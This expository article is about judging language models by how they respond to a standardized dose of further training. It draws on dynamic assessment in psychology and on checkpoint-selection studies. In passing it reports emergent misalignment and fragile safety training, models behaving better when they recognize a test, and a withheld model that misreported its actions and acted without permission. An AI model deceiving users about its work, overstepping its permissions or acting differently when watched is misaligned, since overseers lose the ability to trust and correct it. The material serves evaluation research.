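# Evaluating language models by how they respond to a standardized dose of further training

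## What it means to test a model by training it

A language model is a program that continues text, and what it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Developers usually evaluate a model by asking it questions and scoring the answers. This is static evaluation, because the weights don't change during the test. Most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, work this way.

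An alternative is to train every candidate model a little further, in the same way, and judge each by how it behaves afterwards. Psychologists do something similar in dynamic assessment, where they teach people during a test and score how they respond. Schulz (2026) points out in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* that an evaluation captures a model's answers at one point in time. Two models that answer alike can therefore get the same score even if the next round of training would change one far more than the other. Models usually do get more training, because developers update them and customers adapt them.

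### Checkpoints and kinds of training

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Most developers keep these private, but in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every intermediate checkpoint of an open model family along with its training data.

Developers routinely choose among checkpoints, and the choice can affect alignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives an example from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow and bad, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Models trained on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned in this way, but copies saved at step 8 did the coding task just as well and were still aligned. A developer who tests both copies without training them further will pick the earlier one.

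Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. All later training is post-training, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good responses to prompts. Preference optimization trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the better response more likely relative to the worse one. The older method of doing this first trains a separate model to predict which response people prefer, a step that direct preference optimization (DPO) skips. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes answers and a program checks them, for instance by running the code or comparing the final number. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers that pass. The reasoning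 version of Olmo 3 went through all three kinds of post-training, in that order.

Any of these can be done with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which greatly reduces the number of weights to train. The method in *LoRA* (2021) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. This is convenient for testing because an evaluator can train an adapter, measure the result and discard the adapter.

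### Where an alignment score comes from

The aligned rate is the share of a model's answers on a test set that count as aligned. To measure it, an evaluator has the model answer a set of prompts, then has a second AI model, the judge, score each answer. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) did this with harmful requests in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. A safety classifier gave each answer a 1 if it was safe and a 0 if it was not, and the average was the score.

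Studies of emergent misalignment use a finer scale. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) asks a model eight harmless questions 50 times each, for a total of 400 answers. A judge rates every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and separately for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. These are the usual cut-offs, and *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also uses them.

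The coherence rating is meant to keep gibberish from being counted as malice. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the judge is instructed to ignore human values when rating coherence, so a cruel answer can get full marks if it is clear. The coherence rating matters more when the test comes after training, because training can break a model's ability to answer at all. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Some of the models then replied to safety questions with a single character, and the automated judge marked many of those replies as unsafe, even though answering a dangerous request with "B" is useless but harmless. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the choice of test prompts and judge could change the conclusion about how fine-tuning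 had affected safety, so an aligned rate should be read as a result for the particular prompts and judge used.

### The probe and the dose

A training probe gives a model a fixed amount of further training and then measures its behaviour. The name can be confusing because "probe" is also used in AI research for a small classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) to find out what information they contain. Unlike a training probe, this classifier doesn't change the model's weights.

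The dose is the further training. Suppose checkpoints A and B both have an aligned rate of 90%, so static evaluation cannot distinguish them. After the same dose, A scores 95% and B scores 80%.

Something close to this has happened with real models, though in mathematics rather than alignment. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained one copy of a model on 579 worked solutions, about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions, once each. Both copies solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then trained both on 8,544 everyday instructions, once each, that did not teach mathematics. Afterward, the copy that had seen each solution once solved 94.8% of the problems, while the copy that had seen fewer solutions repeatedly fell from 95.4% to 86.0%.

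A description of a dose has to include its data, training method, learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and number of steps. Sheikh also tried a much shorter dose of the same kind of instructions, 20 steps instead of 267, but at three times the learning rate, and the drilled copy dropped to 59.3%. The long dose did no damage when Sheikh merged the old adapter into the weights and trained a new one. Reporting only that both models "received the same instructions" would have left out most of what decided the result.

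Researchers also mean different things by giving models the same training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) fine-tunes successive checkpoints of three open models on the same datasets but picks the best learning rate for each checkpoint. This gives every checkpoint the same opportunity to learn, but not necessarily the same dose of training. The training method can also vary. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to prepare models for a test, whereas earlier work used supervised fine-tuning.

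### Level, response and the sham dose

There are two ways to score the outcome. The post-dose level is the score after the dose, which is 95% for A and 80% for B. The response score measures change. Its simplest form is the post-dose level minus the starting level, which is +5 points for A and −10 points for B.

A and B started with the same score, so both measures put A first. Add a checkpoint C that starts at 60% and ends at 90%. C ranks behind A by level but far ahead by response, having gained 30 points. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found the same disagreement between the two measures in 56 real models. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on a test of general knowledge and 19 on school mathematics. Once every model had trained on the same material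 for these tests, the gap was gone. Old and new models are therefore about equally good by post-dose level, while the old ones rank higher by response. It would be odd to favour the old models for their much larger gains, which probably came from having practised less beforehand.

The simple response score has another weakness: it credits the content of the dose with everything that happened during training. Training can disturb a model whatever it contains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on benign data written by people. The remedy is a sham dose, which runs the same procedure without the content under study. The response score is then

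response score = level after the dose − level after the sham dose.

If model B falls from 90% to 82% with a sham dose, and from 90% to 80% with the real dose, its response score is −2, not −10, because 8 of the 10 points it lost came from being trained at all.

Few studies use the term, but some include the control. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that in the original work on emergent misalignment, training on insecure code made models misbehave broadly, but training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not. So training on code was not enough to cause the misbehavior. Schulz similarly used reference copies, which received the training that all copies shared but not the reward learning.

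### Three readings of one result

Go back to A at 95% and B at 80%. What the numbers mean depends on what was in the dose.

If the further training was practice for the test, the result looks like a measure of potential, showing that model A can reach a higher level than model B after the same preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, interpret their results this way after fine-tuning 61 models on the training material of 24 benchmarks, though these tested knowledge and reasoning, not alignment. This interpretation fits what Lambert calls the elicitation view, that post-training mostly draws out abilities the pretrained model already has. Lambert expects that view to hold only for light post-training, but a test dose would normally be light. Some developers already train models a little before measuring them. *How to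 Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) tests models after supervised fine-tuning because some improvements on long documents appear only then.

If the dose had nothing to do with alignment, or was harmful, then A held up and B eroded, and the result measures resistance, which is how little a model's aligned behaviour deteriorates under such training. Bakman and colleagues compared two versions of a small Llama model that both gave safe answers to at least 95% of the requests in one set of harmful prompts. After a single training step on 32 ordinary instructions, one version still answered 97% of them safely and the other only 9%. They had built the fragile version on purpose, and they leave open whether normal training ever produces one like it.

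The dose could also have been corrective, made up of correct examples of the behaviour that the model was getting wrong. In that case, A's behaviour would have improved while B's got worse. Correctability is how far a given amount of corrective training improves a model's behaviour, and it can be surprisingly high. In *An Emergent Mirage*, misalignment fell sharply within five steps, after 40 examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* likewise reports that a small number of correct answers was enough, but warns that this may not hold for other kinds of misalignment.

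Whether a response score is good or bad therefore depends on the dose. If a checkpoint stays at exactly 90% whatever anyone trains it on, that is an excellent result after a harmful dose but a poor one after a corrective dose, because the training has not reduced the 10% of answers that are wrong. A model's resistance also doesn't determine how correctable it is. The drilled model in Sheikh's experiments lost its reasoning easily, but five steps of reasoning training brought nearly all of it back. The re-aligned model in *An Emergent Mirage* could be misaligned again.

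### The question and the positions on it

Should alignment evaluation move from testing models as they stand to testing how they respond to a standard dose of training? There are four positions:

- Judge the model as it stands, because those are the weights that people will use.
- Give every model the same training first and compare the post-dose levels, because models come to a test with different amounts of preparation.
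- Prefer the model with the most resistance, because later training could undo its good behaviour.
- Prefer the model with the most correctability, because developers will find faults later and will need to fix them.

One can hold more than one of these views. Zhang and colleagues argue for equal training but still consider direct testing the right way to find out how a model performs as released. The last two views conflict if some models are easier to change than others, both for better and for worse.

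The positions differ on three issues. The first is reliability, the share of the variation in scores between models that reflects real differences rather than noise. A response score is one noisy measurement minus another, and the training adds randomness of its own. The second is what the scores mean. Identical training is not an identical test if the data is new to one model and familiar to another, or if it moves one model's weights much further. The third is incremental validity, which is what a score predicts beyond what scores that are easier to obtain already predict. A training probe needs the answers and judge that a static test needs, plus a training run for every candidate and another for every sham dose, so it has to predict something about a model's later behaviour that the static test could not.

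## How psychologists test people by teaching them

Psychologists usually trace the idea of testing people by teaching them to Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who died in 1934. Vygotsky thought two children with the same test score could be at different levels of development. Suppose Ana and Ben each solve 10 of 20 puzzles alone. With some help from an adult, Ana solves 17 and Ben solves 11. An ordinary test would give them the same score, but Ana seems much closer to mastering the rest. Vygotsky called the range between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help the zone of proximal development, which in this example contains seven puzzles for Ana and one for Ben.

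Vygotsky died before he could fully develop the idea. Other people had similar ideas, and *Dynamic assessment precursors* (Murphy, 2008) lists several of them, including the psychometrician Kern, who in 1930 treated people's response to training as a sign of their aptitude. The main procedures came later, mostly between the 1960s and the 1980s, in response to the complaint that ordinary tests depend heavily on what people have already learned. Children who have had poor opportunities to learn therefore tend to underperform (Vogelaar et al., 2017), and a low score could mean either that a child has trouble learning or that nobody taught the child.

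Examiners aren't allowed to help with the problems on an intelligence test, because psychologists usually regard help as a source of error (Elliott, Resing and Beckmann, *Dynamic assessment*, 2018). *The Learning Potential Assessment Device* (Feuerstein, Falik and Feuerstein, 2023) gives the example of a psychologist who concludes from an IQ of 55 that a child can't think abstractly, even though the child has learned to read, write and do basic arithmetic. The older language models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested were in a similar position to children with little schooling.

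### Five procedures

The simplest procedure is to test, train and test again. Poehner (2008), in *Prevailing Models of Dynamic Assessment*, describes how the American psychologist Milton Budoff did this with established tests such as Raven's matrices, in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern. After the first test, an experimenter taught the children strategies for solving the problems and then tested them again. Budoff standardized both the tests and the teaching, so the examiner could not adapt either. He used the two scores to sort children into high scorers, who did well from the start; gainers, who improved after training; and nongainers, who did badly both times. Ana would probably count as a gainer and Ben as a nongainer.

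Jürgen Guthke's learning tests, developed in Leipzig, teach people during the test. In one of them, people see rows of shapes paired with words from an invented language and have to work out which words complete the pattern. After the first wrong answer, the examiner only asks the person to think again. After further wrong answers, the examiner tells the person to look for the most relevant rows, then points out those rows, and then says what to compare in them. If the person still can't solve it, the examiner gives the answer and explains it. The wording and order of the hints are fixed, but people who make more mistakes get more of them. Poehner reports that the score depends on the number of hints and the time taken. Guthke also produced a profile of each person's errors and the kinds of help that worked, which teachers could use before giving a parallel version of the test.

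Joseph Campione and Ann Brown used a similar ladder of hints, called graduated prompts. Once a child could solve the original type of problem without help, they moved on to transfer problems. Near transfer problems combined the same principles in new ways, far transfer problems also required a new but related rule, and "very far" transfer problems were harder still. The examiner kept offering hints from the same kind of script when the child got stuck. Campione and Brown scored how many hints a child needed to reach the criterion and how far the child could then extend what they had learned. Two children who both solve every original problem can therefore get different results.

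In Jerry Carlson and Karl Heinz Wiedl's approach, testing-the-limits, the examiner changes the conditions of the test rather than giving a separate lesson, for example by asking people to think aloud or to explain why their answer is right and the others are wrong. The prompts are standardized, though the examiner can interrupt to use them when needed. The results include ordinary scores and a profile based partly on what people said. Dillon (1979) used this kind of design in *Improving Validity By Testing for Competence*, giving Raven's matrices and a set of Piagetian tasks to 120 hearing-impaired children. Each child took them under one of six conditions, including the standard procedure, simple feedback and talking through the problem. According to Poehner, studies consistently find that talking helps people who usually do badly on ordinary tests more than people who already do well. Some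 of the low scorers may already have had the necessary skill but not used it.

Reuven Feuerstein gave the examiner by far the most freedom. He worked in Israel with children whom schools had labelled as slow or disabled, many of them immigrants. His Learning Potential Assessment Device is a battery of tests, and the examiner decides which ones to use, how long to spend on them and how to help. In one test, the examiner points to five squares in a grid of 25, and about ten seconds later the child has to mark them from memory. They repeat this until the child gets the pattern right three times in a row. If the child has trouble, the examiner tries to find the cause and teaches a strategy to address it. They then repeat the procedure with new patterns to see whether the old one interferes with remembering them.

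Feuerstein called this kind of help mediated learning. The examiner deliberately selects and interprets things for the child, and tries to teach something useful beyond the current problem. If a child describes part of a puzzle as "green and black lines", for instance, the examiner leads the child toward the general ideas of colour and shape, because later puzzles will need them. The examiner then produces a profile of the child's modifiability rather than a score, describing what changed, whether the change lasted and transferred to other tasks, and how much help it took. Feuerstein and colleagues don't consider modifiability itself fixed, because they expect further teaching to increase it.

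### Comparing people or understanding one person

To illustrate the main disagreement, Poehner describes a language teacher who has prepared a set of hints for her students. She comes to a pair struggling with something she didn't foresee. If she improvises, she will probably help them more and learn more about what they find difficult. But she can no longer compare their results fairly with those of classmates who got only the prepared hints.

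Budoff wanted a script because he thought Feuerstein's procedure made it hard to separate what the examiner had contributed from what the student understood. Feuerstein and colleagues largely agree, and consider the examiner as responsible for the change as the person being tested, but they reply that comparing people was never the purpose. They also question whether a script treats everyone alike. A child who has failed many tests may take a neutral examiner's silence as indifference or hostility, and stop trying. If they are right, some of the difference between children's results on a scripted test comes from how the children react to the script.

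The same worry led Feuerstein to avoid starting with an unaided test. According to *A review of South African research in the field of dynamic assessment* (Murphy and Maree, 2006), he thought a poor first result could hold the child back. But without an unaided first score, nobody can calculate how much the child improved.

Research on the test and research on the teaching have partly separated. Elliott and colleagues use "dynamic testing" for work that is mainly about the test and "dynamic assessment" for work that is mainly about the teaching that follows, although many psychologists use the terms interchangeably. Elliott once travelled abroad to see a leading researcher demonstrate a set of dynamic tests, and asked how they could be used to help children. The researcher said that was not his concern. Elliott and colleagues think neither kind of work has fully succeeded. Dynamic testing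 has taught researchers a good deal about how children solve problems but little about how to teach a particular child, and the support for dynamic assessment still comes mainly from case studies.

Veerbeek and Vogelaar (2025), in *Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs*, say that psychologists underuse dynamic tests partly because the tests seem to take so much time and labour. The two researchers tried a version that consists only of the training, with graduated prompts.

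### The scores

Let X be a person's score before the teaching and Y the post-test score, which is 17 for Ana and 11 for Ben. Many researchers interpret X as the child's actual level and Y as the potential level. *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items* does this, following Vygotsky.

The gain is

gain = Y − X.

Ana gained 7 points and Ben gained 1. Gains are often noisy, and they put people who start near the top at a disadvantage. Chloe, who went from 18 to 19, also gained only 1 point, but she could have gained at most 2.

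The residualized gain is meant to correct for this by comparing people with others who started at the same level:

residualized gain = Y − (a + bX).

The part in brackets is the post-test score expected from someone's starting score, and a and b come from fitting a straight line to everyone's scores. Suppose a is 6 and b is 0.7. Someone who starts at 10 is expected to end at 13, so Ana's residualized gain is +4 and Ben's is −2. Chloe's expected score is 18.6, so her residualized gain is +0.4. She and Ben had the same gain, but she did slightly better than expected and he did worse. The drawback is that a person's residualized gain can change when other people join or leave the group.

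The hint score adds up the hints given on each problem:

number of hints = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ.

When the score measures how much help a person needed, a lower number is better. Some researchers instead award more points for answers that took less help. Either kind of score can disagree with the gain in test results. In *Learning Potential as a Dynamic Component of Academic Intelligence* (2026), 23 learners of English took two reading tests, and prompts raised their average from 45 to 47 on the easier test and from 30 to 41 on the harder one. Judging by the gain, they benefited more on the harder test. But the prompts they needed became more explicit as that test went on, and less explicit during the easier one. By that measure, they seem to have learned more on the easier test, unless the order of the questions explains the pattern.

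Rated modifiability is the examiner's judgement of how the person responded, so it has no formula. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dynamic Assessment Guidance Tool* tells speech-language pathologists to report it with the pre-test and post-test results, and gives them questions to consider.

### What the procedures would look like for models

Each procedure suggests a way of testing a language model:

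| Procedure with people | Possible test of a model | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Budoff's test-train-test | Give every checkpoint the same fixed dose and test it before and after | Post-dose level or response score |
| Campione and Brown's graduated prompts | Increase the dose until the aligned rate reaches a criterion, then test on less familiar prompts | Smallest dose that was enough, and aligned rate on the new prompts |
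| Guthke's learning tests | Try doses aimed at different kinds of error | Amount of training needed, and which kind fixed which errors |
| Carlson and Wiedl's testing-the-limits | Leave the weights alone and vary the instructions or feedback | Aligned rate under each condition |
| Feuerstein's mediated learning | Have a researcher study the model's errors and choose the next training data accordingly | A description of what changed and what it took |

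Developers choosing between checkpoints need to compare them, so a fixed dose or a search for the smallest sufficient dose suits them best. Feuerstein's approach is closer to how developers try to fix a model they have already chosen. It could reveal more about that model, but a good result might depend as much on the researcher as on the checkpoint.

The counterpart of a hint count would be

smallest sufficient dose = the lowest d for which A(d) ≥ c,

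where A(d) is the aligned rate after dose d and c is the criterion. Suppose that the criterion is 95% and that an evaluator tries 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps of corrective training. A checkpoint that gets there in 10 steps is easier to correct than one that needs 40, even if both eventually reach the same level. The comparison with hints isn't exact, though. Each of Guthke's hints gives away more than the one before, while extra training steps may only provide more of the same kind of lesson. An evaluator could get closer by starting with data that states a general principle and moving on to worked examples if that fails.

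Testing-the-limits is the odd one out because it doesn't train the model at all. By the definitions used here it is a form of static evaluation, but it can still measure a response to help. Cui and Sachan (2025) did this in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*. They gave eight Llama models school mathematics problems and a text classification task, with and without solved examples in the prompt. A question x belongs to a model's zone of proximal development if

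score on x without examples < τ and score on x with examples > τ,

where τ is the threshold for an acceptable answer. The other two zones contain the questions that the model can answer without examples and those that it can't answer even with them. For each question, Cui and Sachan searched for the examples that made the correct answer most likely, so the help came from something like an examiner who knows the answer. Even so, they could not try every possible set of examples, and the true zones may be larger.

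The models differed more in what they could do with help than in what they could do alone. In mathematics, the average overlap between two models was 0.84 for the questions they could answer without examples, but 0.58 for their zones of proximal development. Larger sets overlap more by chance, which may explain some of the difference. Cui and Sachan also fine-tuned one of the models and found that it had more trouble learning the questions in its zone than those it could already answer, and the most trouble with those beyond that zone. Examples in a prompt might therefore indicate, with little computation, which questions training will help with. This doesn't establish that they can predict which of two checkpoints will respond better to training.

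The biggest difference between testing children and testing models is that an evaluator can copy a model. A child who gets the third hint has already had the first two, so nobody can find out whether the third would have worked alone. The evaluator of a model can start from identical copies of a checkpoint and give one 10 steps of training, another 40, and another a different kind of data. Running these doses separately is better than saving copies along one long run, because developers often lower the learning rate as training proceeds, and the first 10 steps of a 40-step run may then differ from a 10-step dose. The evaluator can also repeat a dose on several copies, with the data in a different order each time, to see how much of the result is due to chance.

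Copying also makes control conditions easier. Psychologists usually have to use other people as controls. *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample* (2025), for example, divides its participants into training, practice and control groups, and any comparison between them depends on the groups being similar at the start. An evaluator can give the real dose and the sham dose to copies of the same checkpoint. Feuerstein's reason for skipping the first test also doesn't apply, since a bad result can't discourage a model.

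The human procedures measure how people respond to help, so they are natural precedents for measuring a model's potential or correctability. They offer little guidance on measuring resistance, which concerns whether new training damages behaviour the model already had. Psychologists don't teach children to reason badly in order to see how well their good habits hold up. Feuerstein's grid test does look for interference between lessons, but only for whether an old pattern makes a new one harder to learn.

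## The case for judging the model as it stands

The simplest reason to test a model without training it further is that people will use it as it is. If an assistant lies about what it has done, it doesn't help the person relying on it that another 20 steps of training would have fixed the problem.

Static tests also take less compute. If a training run has left 11 checkpoints, an evaluator can test each of them once, for a total of 11 tests. A training probe that gives each checkpoint a real dose and a sham dose, three times each, would take 66 training runs and at least 66 tests.

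A static result is also easier to repeat, because the only randomness is in how the model writes its answers. Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, trained a model to write code that reproduces a picture. They tested one checkpoint twice on the same 945 pictures, and its code ran successfully 81.9% of the time in one test and 83.1% in the other.

Finally, people outside a company often can't train its models, but they can usually send prompts and read the answers, which is all that many static tests need. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide which models and settings to offer, so a customer may not be able to standardize the dose. Closer access also has limits. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an arrangement in which four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate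 alignment and safeguards on site, within an agreed scope. Anyone who wants to compare models from several companies will probably have to use static tests.

### How developers pick a checkpoint

The easiest way to choose a model for deployment is to keep the last checkpoint, because this requires no testing. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common practice.

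The traditional alternative is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The developer holds back some examples from training and measures how much probability each checkpoint gives to the reference answers:

validation loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token of the reference answer),

where N is the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This is quick, because the model doesn't have to write anything. But a model can give a correct answer in different words from the reference, and Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, cite earlier work in which the loss and the quality of the answers diverged during fine-tuning.

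A developer can instead have each checkpoint answer the held-out questions and keep the checkpoint that does best. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answers. For open-ended questions, the developer can use a reward model, which predicts which responses people prefer. People can also compare the answers, which comes closer to measuring what the developer wants to know, but this is slow, and the work grows with the number of checkpoints.

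Averaging avoids choosing a single checkpoint. The developer takes the mean of each weight across several checkpoints:

averaged weights = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ) / k.

The result is a new model, so it still needs a test of its own.

Tian and colleagues used two of these rules in one project. They started reinforcement learning from the last checkpoint of supervised fine-tuning, and started their own method from the last checkpoint of reinforcement learning. For their own method, they used 150 held-out pictures to choose checkpoint 100 from a 125-step run, then evaluated it on the other 945.

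Their results also show where the case for judging a model as it stands is weakest. The rate at which the model's code ran successfully fell from 71.6% to 64.7% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 81.9% after reinforcement learning. The 64.7% would be a good reason not to release the fine-tuned model, but a developer can't tell from it whether that model is a bad place to start reinforcement learning. There is evidence that the best checkpoint after fine-tuning may not be the best after reinforcement learning.

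### Where alignment tests enter the decision

None of these rules selects for alignment unless the held-out questions or the reward model do. Alignment tests often come later, when the developer decides whether to use or release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places them at internal deployment, when the company's staff start using the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists static evaluations as the way to measure known risks. The company combines these evaluations with monitoring during training and deployment, and with adversarial auditing, in which testers try to make the model act in misaligned ways.

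These tests can stop a release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but called it off in late September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help but did badly on alignment tests. It was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more prone to go ahead with tasks without permission, at times turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls it a delay, but Zeff reports that the company would work on the safety of future models instead.

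Both faults were in the model as it stood, and either would have affected users from the first day. OpenAI judged the model partly by comparing it with the one before, a common use of static tests. It had found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

People still have to decide what to do with the results. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Standards for alignment can also change. In 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its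 alignment thresholds, among other measures.

OpenAI has also proposed a decision point during training, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A static test is less adequate there than at release because the model is about to change, and static tests provably cannot certify how a model will behave after an update.

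Static tests can also miss problems in a model that nobody has changed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. When employees used it, it failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access. A training probe might not have caught these failures either. They appeared when people gave the model long tasks, so the evaluators needed longer and more realistic tests, whether or not they trained the model first.

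Evaluation awareness, which OpenAI discusses as an issue for static evaluations, could also affect training probes. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and a training probe ends with a test that the model might recognize.

### Does choosing a checkpoint help?

Chang and colleagues examined how much developers gain by choosing a checkpoint instead of keeping the last one. Their main analysis covers 60 completed fine-tuning runs in mathematics, drawn from 19 combinations of model, task and training setup. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion weights, and each run used about 2,700 training examples and produced 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. The choice could matter because, in the larger set of 75 runs that includes these 60, the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points.

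They compared three rules for selecting a checkpoint. The first keeps the checkpoint with the most correct answers on the validation questions, and the second keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. The third, which doesn't require an answer key, takes the most common answer to each question across the run's checkpoints and keeps the checkpoint that gave those answers most often.

For each rule, Chang and colleagues varied the number of validation examples from 32 to the full set of 305 to 313, while keeping the checkpoints and the final test the same. They averaged over 200 ways of drawing the smaller sets. The final test used separate questions, and they measured three gains on it:

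- **More validation data:** accuracy when choosing with the full set, minus accuracy when choosing with 32 examples.
- **Over validation loss:** accuracy of the chosen checkpoint, minus accuracy of the one with the lowest loss.
- **Over the last checkpoint:** accuracy of the chosen checkpoint, minus accuracy of the last one.

Suppose the last checkpoint scores 70.0%, the one with the lowest validation loss scores 69.3%, and the one with the most correct validation answers scores 70.0%. Choosing by correct answers then gains 0.7 points over choosing by validation loss, but nothing over using the last checkpoint.

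That is almost exactly what happened. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Runs and selection rule | More validation data | Over validation loss | Over the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct answers | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Mathematics, agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
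| Mathematics, validation loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
| Common sense, correct answers | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Common sense, agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Common sense, validation loss | +0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

More data helped both rules that use written answers. Both beat validation loss, but neither clearly beat the last checkpoint. Developers who used validation loss would have done better not to choose at all.

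The common-sense results come from 12 new runs in four configurations, with up to 1,024 validation questions and 4,000 test questions. These results are especially useful because Chang and colleagues fixed the plan before training and the choice of checkpoints before the final test, whereas the main mathematics analysis reused existing runs. The team also tried 1,024 validation questions on 12 of the existing school mathematics runs. The extra data improved the results of choosing by correct answers by 0.40 points (0.06 to 0.66), but the gain over the last checkpoint was still uncertain, at 0.35 points (−0.36 to 1.34).

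An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that choosing a checkpoint is useless, and Chang and colleagues call these results unresolved. Individual results also varied a good deal around the averages. Choosing by correct answers beat the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 mathematics configurations and did worse in 10. These runs steadily lowered the learning rate, so the final steps probably changed the models little, which may have made the last checkpoint unusually hard to beat. The study measured the accuracy of fairly small models on questions with definite answers, and results for alignment could differ.

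### Why the best-looking checkpoint disappoints

When a developer tests many checkpoints on the same questions, some checkpoints will, by luck, score higher than they deserve. Picking the checkpoint with the highest score favours the lucky ones. If the developer then reports that same score, it will tend to overstate how good the checkpoint is. Chang and colleagues call this same-item optimism.

To measure the optimism, they split the test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. They did this for all 75 runs, with 200 different splits. The chosen checkpoint beat the last by 1.33 points on the questions used to choose it, but by only 0.05 on the other half. The optimism is the difference, about 1.29 points (1.01 to 1.59). Choosing by agreement produced less optimism, 0.31 points, perhaps because that rule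 never uses the correct answers.

The same thing can happen with an aligned rate. If a developer uses one set of prompts to pick the safest of 30 checkpoints, they need a new set to measure how safe it is.

### Choosing during reinforcement learning

The last checkpoint may be a worse choice after reinforcement learning, where performance can vary widely from one checkpoint to the next. Nguyen and colleagues developed a way to choose a checkpoint without validation data. It uses the training log, which already contains the model's answers, their rewards and the probability the model gave to each token.

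Their method looks back over a window of recent training, 100 steps in the main experiments. The model answers each training question eight times, and the method calculates how uncertain it was about each answer:

uncertainty = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. It averages this over the eight answers and keeps only the most uncertain questions, for instance the top 3%. The checkpoint's score is the average reward on those questions. With eight questions per step, the window contains 800, so a 3% cut-off leaves 24. The idea is that success on questions the model finds hard is a better sign of general ability than success on easy ones.

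Nguyen and colleagues tried this with three models of about a billion weights or fewer and three sets of training problems, running each combination three times. Every run lasted 1,000 steps and produced ten checkpoints. They compared the chosen checkpoints on four mathematics tests, for a total of 36 comparisons. By their count, their method was best or tied for best in 20 of them, while keeping the last checkpoint was best or tied in 7. Choosing by reward on separate validation questions did surprisingly badly and was never best when the models had trained on competition problems.

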